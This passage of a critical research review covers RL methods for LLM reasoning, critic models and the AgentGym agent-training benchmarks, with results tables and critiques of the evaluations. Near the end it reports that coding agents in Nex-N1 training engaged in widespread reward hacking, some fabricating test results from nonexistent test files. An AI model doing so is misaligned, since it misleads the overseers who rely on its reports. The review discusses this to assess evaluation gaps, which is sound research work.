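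R3 needs at least one correct worked solution to every training problem. This takes less work than labelling each step, but it limits training to problems that somebody has already solved. The supervision is also only roughly step by step. If the model starts halfway through a solution and fails, the mistake could be in any later step, and if it reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, it still earns a reward of 1.

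### DeepSeek-R1 and the return of partial solutions

In 2025 it began to look as if models could do without demonstrations. The standard recipe had been SFT on worked solutions followed by RL, until the Chinese company DeepSeek challenged it by training DeepSeek-R1-Zero with RL alone (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025, *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*). The better-known DeepSeek-R1 also had some SFT. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes RL from checkable rewards as now the standard tool for improving reasoning in mathematics and code.

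This works when the base model sometimes succeeds. *ExpRL* (2026) stresses that the result depends on the range of solutions the base model can already produce. If every attempt in a GRPO group fails, each reward equals the group's average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The difficulty that motivated R3 therefore remains for the hardest problems.

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, measured how often this happens. A model with 1.7 billion parameters failed 147 of 2,000 competition problems in all 64 attempts. After 1,200 steps of ordinary GRPO, it still failed all eight attempts on more than three quarters of those 147. Before that training, the model solved 34% of the 147 at least once in eight attempts when the prompt included the first quarter of a stronger model's solution, compared with 2.2% without help.

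They then trained on 128 of these problems with an R3-style mixture of starting points. The model averaged 45.2% on nine benchmarks, compared with 44.3% after ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems. With a smaller model, the mixture averaged 30.6% and GRPO 31.3%. Zhu and Han's own method did better than both, with 47.3% on the larger model and 34.0% on the smaller. It shortens the hint for a problem whenever the model succeeds with less help and never lengthens it, so the model practises more and more without hints. They present this as training with a sixteenth of the data, but the comparison leaves out the work of producing the hints, which came from solutions written by DeepSeek-V3.2, a much stronger model. Ordinary GRPO had no such help.

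Amani and colleagues also adjust the hint for each problem. On an artificial task with 16 dependent steps, their method succeeded in under 700 training iterations, while R3 had reached only 80% of the full reward after more than 16,000. Neither their method nor ordinary RL helped models that had already seen most types of problem in training.

Other work changes where the partial solutions come from or how training uses them. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) takes them from the base model's own earlier successes, so it needs no human or stronger teacher, but the model must have succeeded at least once. *ExpRL* hides the reference solution from the model and gives it to a judge, which awards credit for partial progress. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) returns to process supervision and credits the correct early steps of an attempt that later fails.

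### A second model as critic

In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024) split problem-solving between two models. An actor attempts the problem, a critic comments on the steps up to the first mistake, and the actor tries again. In one example, the actor had to count the positive integers x for which x² + 4x + 4 is less than 20. It rewrote the condition as (x + 2)² < 16 and answered 5. The critic pointed out that the 16 should be 20, and the actor gave the correct answer, 2.

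To train the critic, the group needed solutions with mistakes. The actor, based on Llama 3 8B, produced some by sampling repeatedly, some by continuing a correct solution from a chosen step with more randomness, and some by inserting a specified error. GPT-4o wrote the critiques. For each faulty solution, it received a correct solution, the location of the mistake, or both, and for inserted errors it also received a description of the error. It received none of this information for correct solutions. The actor then revised each faulty solution ten times using the critique, and the group kept the critique only if more than 30% of the revisions were correct. The final dataset had 76,321 critiques of solutions to about 15,000 problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

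A critic of the same size raised the actor's accuracy from 54.8% to 63.3% on GSM8K and from 17.2% to 24.3% on MATH. A 70-billion-parameter critic raised it to 76.9% on GSM8K and 33.9% on MATH. When the group sorted the problems into five levels by how many of 100 attempts the actor got right, the critic made little difference on the easiest problems and helped most with hard ones. Some of this help may come from the critic solving the problem itself. In the example above, the critic's comment included the correct count.

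The critic also helped in training. In ordinary self-improvement, a model samples solutions to its training problems, keeps the correct ones and learns from them. Easy problems yield many correct solutions and hard ones very few, so the training data become less and less varied. Xi and colleagues sent the wrong solutions to the critic and added every correct revision to the training data. After three rounds, the actor scored 75.5% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH without a critic at test time, compared with 64.6% and 20.2% after ordinary self-improvement. Using the critic at test time as well added at most 0.3 points, so the actor seems to have already learned most of what it could from the critic's feedback.

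### Critics without a stronger teacher

GPT-4o was better at mathematics than the models it helped to train, but the strongest models have no better model to learn from. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained critics by reinforcement learning, after a first round of supervised fine-tuning on critiques from a small model.

The obvious way to reward a critic is by whether the actor's revised answer is correct. The group tried three versions of this reward, and none worked well. Two produced overly cautious critics, which preserved correct answers but corrected few wrong ones. The third produced aggressive critics, which corrected more mistakes but also led the actor to change correct answers to wrong ones. In all three cases, the critic did not learn to tell right answers from wrong ones.

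Critique-RL first trains the critic to judge whether the actor's original answer is correct, with a reward of 1 for a right judgment and 0 otherwise. In the second stage, the critic receives a reward when the revised answer is correct, plus a smaller reward for a right judgment, while a KL penalty keeps it close to the critic from the first stage.

With 7-billion-parameter models, adding the critic raised the actor's accuracy from 45.7% to 58.4% on MATH, from 75.7% to 87.7% on GSM8K and from 63.4% to 65.8% on AQuA, a multiple-choice set. The average gain is the 9.02% reported in the abstract. The critic beat its strongest rival, from *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an average of 3.9 points. SCoRe, which trains the actor to correct itself, reached 56.5% on MATH, so part of the case for a separate critic is the convenience of using it with other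 actors.

In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a critic from two agents that can run Python to check calculations. The "forward" agent checks whether each step follows from the one before, and the "backward" agent starts from the answer and checks that it meets the problem's conditions. The group then trained one 4-billion-parameter model to play both roles, first on 15,000 synthetic examples and then with GRPO, rewarding correct verdicts and penalising wrong ones.

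In the main test, the verifier chose the best of up to 128 solutions to each problem. Its choices were correct for 79.0% of a 500-problem sample of MATH. The headline gain of 25.2 points is over a reward model that gives each solution a single score, which reached 53.8%. A more informative comparison is with Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode, an ordinary model of the same size, which reached 72.4%. On GSM8K, a reward model that scores individual steps beat the new verifier, 95.4% to 93.3%. The verifier also uses far more tokens than the base model, 8,349 per verification compared with 2,560.

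### When there is no answer key

Xi and colleagues present critics as a contribution to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models on tasks that people find hard to judge. To test this, they had a 7-billion-parameter critic supervise a 72-billion-parameter actor. On the MATH sample, the actor's accuracy rose only from 79.1% to 80.3%, but the critic's verdicts were correct 89.2% of the time. A small model can therefore learn to judge a larger one on familiar problems.

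The result on TheoremQA, a set of university-level science questions the critic had not trained on, is much less reassuring. The critic's verdicts were right 46.6% of the time, compared with 21% to 23% for rival critics, and the group reports this as a large improvement. But only 21.4% of the actor's first answers were right, so a critic that rejected every answer would have scored about 79%. The group's critic still accepted many wrong answers, and the rivals seem to have accepted nearly all of them.

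Even on mathematics, these critics learn from the answer key, which determines which GPT-4o critiques are kept for training and supplies the rewards in Critique-RL. Relying on the key can also mislead critics about reasoning. When GPT-4o found a fault in a solution with a correct answer, the 2024 project discarded the example because either the solution or GPT-4o might have been mistaken. The critic therefore had no examples of faulty reasoning that led to a correct answer, where feedback on the steps should be most valuable. The critics in Critique-RL also judge individual steps, but their reward depends on their verdict on the whole response.

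Summaries of news articles have no answer key, so Xi and colleagues used a reward model to judge them. The summaries' average score rose from 19.7 to 20.8, and the critic learned to predict the scores much more accurately. However, the same reward model both trained the critic and scored the final summaries, so it's unclear from this experiment whether the summaries got better or merely suited the reward model. Human judges could have settled that, as they did in the first "Secrets of RLHF" report.

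## Training and testing agents: AgentGym, AgentGym-RL and AgentGym2

An agent has to find things out as it goes, whereas a mathematics problem usually contains everything the model needs to solve it. Each action the agent takes also changes what it can do next. To train one, researchers need environments that respond to its actions and report whether it succeeded. Xi's group has built three such systems. He is the first-listed author and a corresponding author of all three papers, sharing first authorship with two colleagues on the earlier two and one on the latest.

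### AgentGym: imitation, then practice

In 2024, researchers mostly turned open models into agents by having them imitate expert demonstrations, which are expensive, or by letting them practise in a single environment, which produced specialists. *AGENTGYM* (Xi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) put 14 existing environments, with 89 types of task, behind a common interface so that one agent could be trained for many tasks. In WebShop, the agent buys products from a simulated store. ALFWorld is a household described in text, SciWorld is a set of school science experiments, BabyAI is a grid of rooms and doors, and TextCraft is a game of making items from Minecraft recipes. The rest include word games, database queries and tools for looking up films or the weather.

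Every environment uses a format called ReAct, in which the agent writes a short thought and then an action, and the environment returns an observation. In one WebShop task, the agent has to find black, large, straight-leg men's trousers under $50. It might start with the thought that it should search, then issue a search command, read the results and click on a product.

The group collected 20,509 instructions and set aside 1,160 as a benchmark, AgentEval. Paid annotators and models such as GPT-4-Turbo supplied demonstrations. The group kept the successful ones as a set of 6,130 trajectories, AgentTraj, and an extended set of 14,485, AgentTraj-L.

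The training method, AgentEvol, works as follows:

1. Imitate. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, learns to reproduce the thoughts and actions in the 6,130 demonstrations.
2. Explore. The agent attempts a larger set of instructions, once each, including many it has no demonstration for.
3. Weight. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 for complete success and 0 for anything less, even where the environment offers partial credit.
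4. Retrain. The group goes back to the initial agent and trains it on the new successes together with the original demonstrations.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat four times. Retraining maximises the average of

r(e, u, τ) · log π(τ | e, u)

where π is the probability the model gives to trajectory τ when it receives instruction u in environment e, and r is the reward. Failed attempts are multiplied by zero, so what remains is imitation of the agent's own successes. Suppose an agent tries one approach to a task 60% of the time and fails, and two others 30% and 10% of the time and succeeds. Without the failures, the successful approaches make up 75% and 25% of the data, and training moves the agent towards those proportions. A task on which every attempt fails teaches it nothing, which is the difficulty that R3 addressed with partial solutions.

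The most informative comparison is between AgentEvol, which had to learn the additional tasks by practice alone, and a model that imitated the larger set of demonstrations.

| Environment | Imitation, 6,130 demonstrations | Imitation, 14,485 demonstrations | AgentEvol | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 66.5 | 73.5 | 76.5 | 15.5 |
| ALFWorld | 77.5 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 67.5 |
| BabyAI | 69.3 | 74.2 | 82.7 | 72.8 |
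| TextCraft | 44.0 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 77.0 |
| SciWorld | 26.4 | 74.5 | 38.0 | 14.4 |
| Film look-up | 5.0 | 5.0 | 60.0 | 95.0 |
| Wordle | 12.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 | 88.0 |

Across the 11 environments, AgentEvol beat training on the larger imitation set on seven, tied on one and lost on three. Some of these margins mean little, since its lead on database queries is a single query out of 200 and the film test has only 20 questions. The heavy loss on SciWorld is more informative. Demonstrations there are the longest, at about 20 rounds each, and an agent that must get so many steps right will seldom succeed completely when practising. AgentEvol also beat GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest commercial models, on four environments and lost on seven, though GPT-4-Turbo had only a few examples in its prompt.

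Xi and his co-authors call this "self-evolution", but the term overstates the agent's independence, because people chose the tasks, environments and rewards. The agents imagined in the 2023 survey would set their own goals. The choice of tasks also affected how much the agent improved. When it could practise only on instructions for which it already had demonstrations, its TextCraft score rose from 44 to 49, compared with 65 when it had the wider set.

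### Learning the task or the interface

AgentGym tests its agents with the same commands they saw in training. A high score could mean that the agent understands what "click" does, or only that it has learned to write "click" at the right moment. To tell these apart, *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) renames the commands in 16 environments from AgentGym and an older benchmark, AgentBench. One version uses synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and another uses meaningless symbols. The tasks stay the same, and the prompt still describes what each command does.

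For AgentGym they fine-tuned four newer models, two from the Qwen3 family and two from Gemma 3, on its demonstrations. These are the scores of Qwen3-8B before and after this training:

| Environment | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 46.0 → 51.0 | 47.0 → 36.5 | 52.0 → 37.5 |
| SciWorld | 60.1 → 86.2 | 55.3 → 67.1 | 50.8 → 59.5 |
| WebShop | 10.8 → 86.4 | 13.3 → 80.4 | 14.6 → 84.7 |

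In ALFWorld, a gain of five points became a loss of more than ten once the names changed. With symbols, all four models did worse in ALFWorld than before training. More than half the gain disappeared in SciWorld, but nearly all of it remained in WebShop, so the demonstrations taught this model a good deal about shopping.

When the ALFWorld command "go to" was changed to "navigate to", the trained agents kept issuing "go to" even after repeated messages that it was invalid. The untrained models almost never did this.

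Gu and colleagues also measured which name agents preferred when offered both at once. For each task, they added one to the number of times each name was used, divided the old name's total by the new name's, and then took the geometric mean over tasks. A score of 1 means no preference, and a higher score means a preference for the old name. In SciWorld the four models scored between 0.2 and 0.9 before training and between 2.7 and 7.7 after it. In Wordle the scores stayed close to 1.

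Training could also hurt performance when the original names were kept. Qwen3-14B solved every Maze and Wordle task before it was trained to imitate AgentGym's demonstrations, and only 32% of each afterwards. Demonstrations that helped Llama 2 may be too poor to help a stronger model.

This criticism applies directly to AgentGym's demonstrations and to the agents that only imitated them. The main experiments include no agent trained with AgentEvol or AgentGym-RL. AgentEvol may well share the weakness, since it starts with imitation and then practises with the same command names. Reinforcement learning doesn't require the agent to match a demonstration, but practice with one fixed set of names does little to teach it to read the commands' descriptions. The problem isn't inevitable, though. In a database environment from AgentBench, the performance gap between old and new names widened early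 in training and later narrowed.

### AgentGym-RL: practice from the start

For its next system, *AgentGym-RL*, the group dropped the imitation stage. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone, mainly with GRPO. They trained the models in TextCraft, BabyAI and SciWorld, along with WebArena, which contains working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites, and Deep Search, in which the agent answers questions with a search engine. The model attempted each task four or eight times and received a reward only at the end of each attempt.

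Much of the work was engineering. For example, TextCraft had a bug that repeatedly copied a list until training ran out of memory and crashed.

The main difficulty was choosing how many turns to allow the agent. In Deep Search, a limit of ten turns produced higher rewards than five at first, but then performance collapsed. With five turns, training was stable but performance eventually stopped improving. Xi and his co-authors attribute the collapse to high variance, to the difficulty of telling which actions had contributed to the reward, and to habits that happened to accompany success.

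*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) helps to explain the variance. GRPO's baseline, the average reward, is the same for every action in a trajectory. Suppose an agent succeeds 25% of the time overall, but 90% of the time once it has found the right web page. GRPO still compares the actions after that point with the 25% average, so it gives them too much credit if the agent succeeds and far too small a penalty if it fails. The paper reports that this mismatch can grow as the number of permitted turns rises, and that in extreme cases the baseline makes the updates noisier than they would be without one.

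Xi's group responded with ScalingInter-RL, which sets a low limit on turns and raises it in stages:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + δ

Here hₜ is the largest number of turns allowed in stage t, and δ is the increase after a set number of training steps. Under a low limit, the agent can complete only the simpler tasks, and it learns to do so efficiently. Later stages give it enough turns to explore, recover from mistakes and attempt harder tasks. R3's staged version faltered at each change of stage. That seems to be less of a problem here, perhaps because the new limit still allows everything the agent could do under the old one.

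| Environment | Qwen2.5-7B | After ordinary RL | After ScalingInter-RL | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 9.8 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 34.0 |
| Deep Search | 18.8 | 34.0 | 38.3 | 49.5 |
| TextCraft | 42.0 | 89.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| BabyAI | 66.7 | 92.2 | 96.7 | 94.4 |
| SciWorld | 1.5 | 50.5 | 57.0 | 41.5 |

The unweighted average rises from 27.7 to 57.5 with ordinary RL and to 61.8 with ScalingInter-RL, while o3, a leading commercial model in mid-2025, averages 62.5. This is a strong result for a model with 7 billion parameters, although it had trained on these environments and o3 presumably had not. Most of the improvement came from ordinary RL. The staged limit added between 2 and 6.5 points, and its 4 points on WebArena amount to two of the 50 test queries, so the better argument for it is that training didn't collapse with it.

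One WebArena task was to open a popular post on the "pittsburgh" forum and subscribe. The untrained model found the forum and then kept clicking the same unresponsive text until it ran out of turns. The trained model hit a "Page not found" error, went back, searched for the forum and subscribed.

Trained agents still failed at some tasks. One agent, asked to measure the melting point of water, picked up the thermometer, failed twice to select the water, and then answered from memory that water melts at 0°C. It received no reward because the task was to do the experiment. Another agent had to find the animal with the longest lifespan and chose a chameleon egg without investigating the parrot egg or the rabbit beside it. All the trained models scored zero on mixing chemicals, while o3 scored 40%. On websites, the trained agents often clicked and scrolled needlessly.

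It isn't clear how much new ability the model gained from training. In SciWorld, the trained model's reported advantage was more than 50 points when each model had a single attempt at a task, but only about 7% when each had 64 attempts and needed one success. The untrained model could evidently complete many of these tasks occasionally, and training made it do so reliably.

Xi and colleagues acknowledge that their agents perform well on the kinds of task they trained on, but that adapting to new environments and unfamiliar tools remains a challenge. They also describe their tasks as relatively simple, and they trained only single agents.

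Later papers have built on the idea of a rising turn limit. *Long-MDR* (2026) uses one for research agents that take more than 75 turns, and combines it with a warm-up stage and a method for restoring exploration when the policy becomes too predictable. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) criticizes ScalingInter-RL for following a fixed schedule. It finds that extra turns stop helping beyond a point that depends on the task, and adjusts the limit using feedback from training.

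### AgentGym2: hidden tools and faulty memories

Both earlier systems give the agent suitable commands and a clear, accurate request, but real users often provide neither. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a harder test of 437 tasks in 27 domains. The agent gets 27 general-purpose tools, such as a browser, a search engine and a code interpreter, as well as access to the whole internet and up to 100 rounds.

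In 182 tasks the agent must combine tools or discover new ones. In one of these, it has to find the World Bank's online data, obtain China's annual GDP figures, build a statistical model to forecast 2023 and calculate the error. In another 57 tasks the agent has to clean messy data before analysing it. The other 198 are searches based on vague descriptions, 84 of which also contain details that the user has misremembered.

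| Model | Average over three runs | Solved at least once in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.15% | 65.68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.17% | 47.82% |
| Nex-N1-671B | 32.19% | 48.52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21.66% | 40.27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.67% | 35.24% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning mode | 4.12% | 8.70% |

These models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, so the scores are no guide to what the best agents can do now. What the experiments show about the sources of difficulty should last longer. The group took tasks with a particular complication and removed it:

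| Complication | GPT-5 with it | GPT-5 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Key information hidden in files | 49.60% | 61.67% |
| Tools the agent must discover | 46.78% | 53.57% |
| Misremembered details | 40.74% | 48.15% |

When the group removed one complication at a time, GPT-5's score rose by 7 to 12 points, but the model still failed nearly 40% or more of the tasks. Much of the difficulty therefore lies elsewhere.

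The most common failures were faulty analysis and ending the search too soon. One user wanted the title of a hand-drawn film in which a frightening, submarine-like vessel swallowed fish. The agent came across *Happy Feet*, a computer-animated film about penguins, and found no evidence of such a scene, but still chose it as the answer. In a data-cleaning task, an agent deleted so many rows with missing values that one of its tables was empty.

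A model's average also conceals how consistent it is. If an agent has probability p of solving a task and its attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance of success in all k attempts = pᵏ

If an agent succeeds on each attempt with probability p = 0.5, it has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 12.5% chance of succeeding all three times. With more attempts, the chance of at least one success rises and the chance of succeeding every time falls. The group saw both effects when it ran the Nex-N1 models repeatedly on 100 tasks. The chance of at least one success matters to someone who can check the answers and keep a good one, while someone who has to trust the agent every time should look at the chance that every attempt succeeds.

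GPT-5 solved 66% of the tasks at least once in three runs. If it had a 46% chance on every task, it would have solved about 84%, so it must be fairly reliable on some tasks and almost always fail on others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Nex-N1-671B solved about the same share of tasks at least once, but Claude had a higher average, so it repeated its successes more often.

Xi has a connection to Nex-N1-671B, the best open model in the table. Xi and colleagues credit its additional training with a gain of 10.5 points over DeepSeek-V3.1, the model its developers started from. Xi and AgentGym2's three other corresponding authors are among the contributors to *Nex-N1* (2025), the model's technical report. Xi's profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, also lists Nex AGI as one of his organisations. *AgentGym2* cites the report but presents the model simply as one of the open-source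 models tested. The connection doesn't make the scores wrong. The tasks are public, and the group found that its automatic grader agreed with human checks 98.9% of the time. But people who helped to build the model also wrote the test, so the model's ranking needs independent confirmation.

### What the rewards and scores leave out

The three systems mostly measure utility, one of the survey's four tests of an agent. None of them measures harmful actions, refusal of dangerous requests or resistance to attack. The first AgentGym paper says in an appendix that agents must not violate human values, calls for stronger supervision, and leaves aligning agents to future work.

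AgentGym-RL left out the category of WebArena tasks in which the agent inserts, updates or deletes content on a site, because such changes interfere with running many attempts in parallel. These are the tasks in which an agent can do damage, so they are also where it could learn to be careful.

AgentGym2 scores an agent only by comparing its short final answer with the correct one, so an agent that deleted a user's files while finding the right answer would still get full marks. The group lists clarifying a user's goals among the abilities it tests, but none of the 27 tools lets the agent ask the user a question. The instructions tell the agent that an answer exists, and only correct answers count towards the score, so an agent gets no more credit for admitting that it doesn't know than for giving a confident wrong answer.

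The misremembered details are the closest thing to an attack in any of the three systems, but they are honest errors. An attacker would choose whatever was most likely to mislead the agent. The agents also browse the open internet, where they could encounter hidden instructions, but AgentGym2 doesn't record how they respond.

To train the Nex-N1 models, the team generated more than 200 agent frameworks and environments, and had another agent read the resulting trajectories a few messages at a time rather than checking only the final results. *Nex-N1* reports "widespread reward hacking" by coding agents, some of which fabricated test results using test files that didn't exist. The team filtered such trajectories out of the training data.
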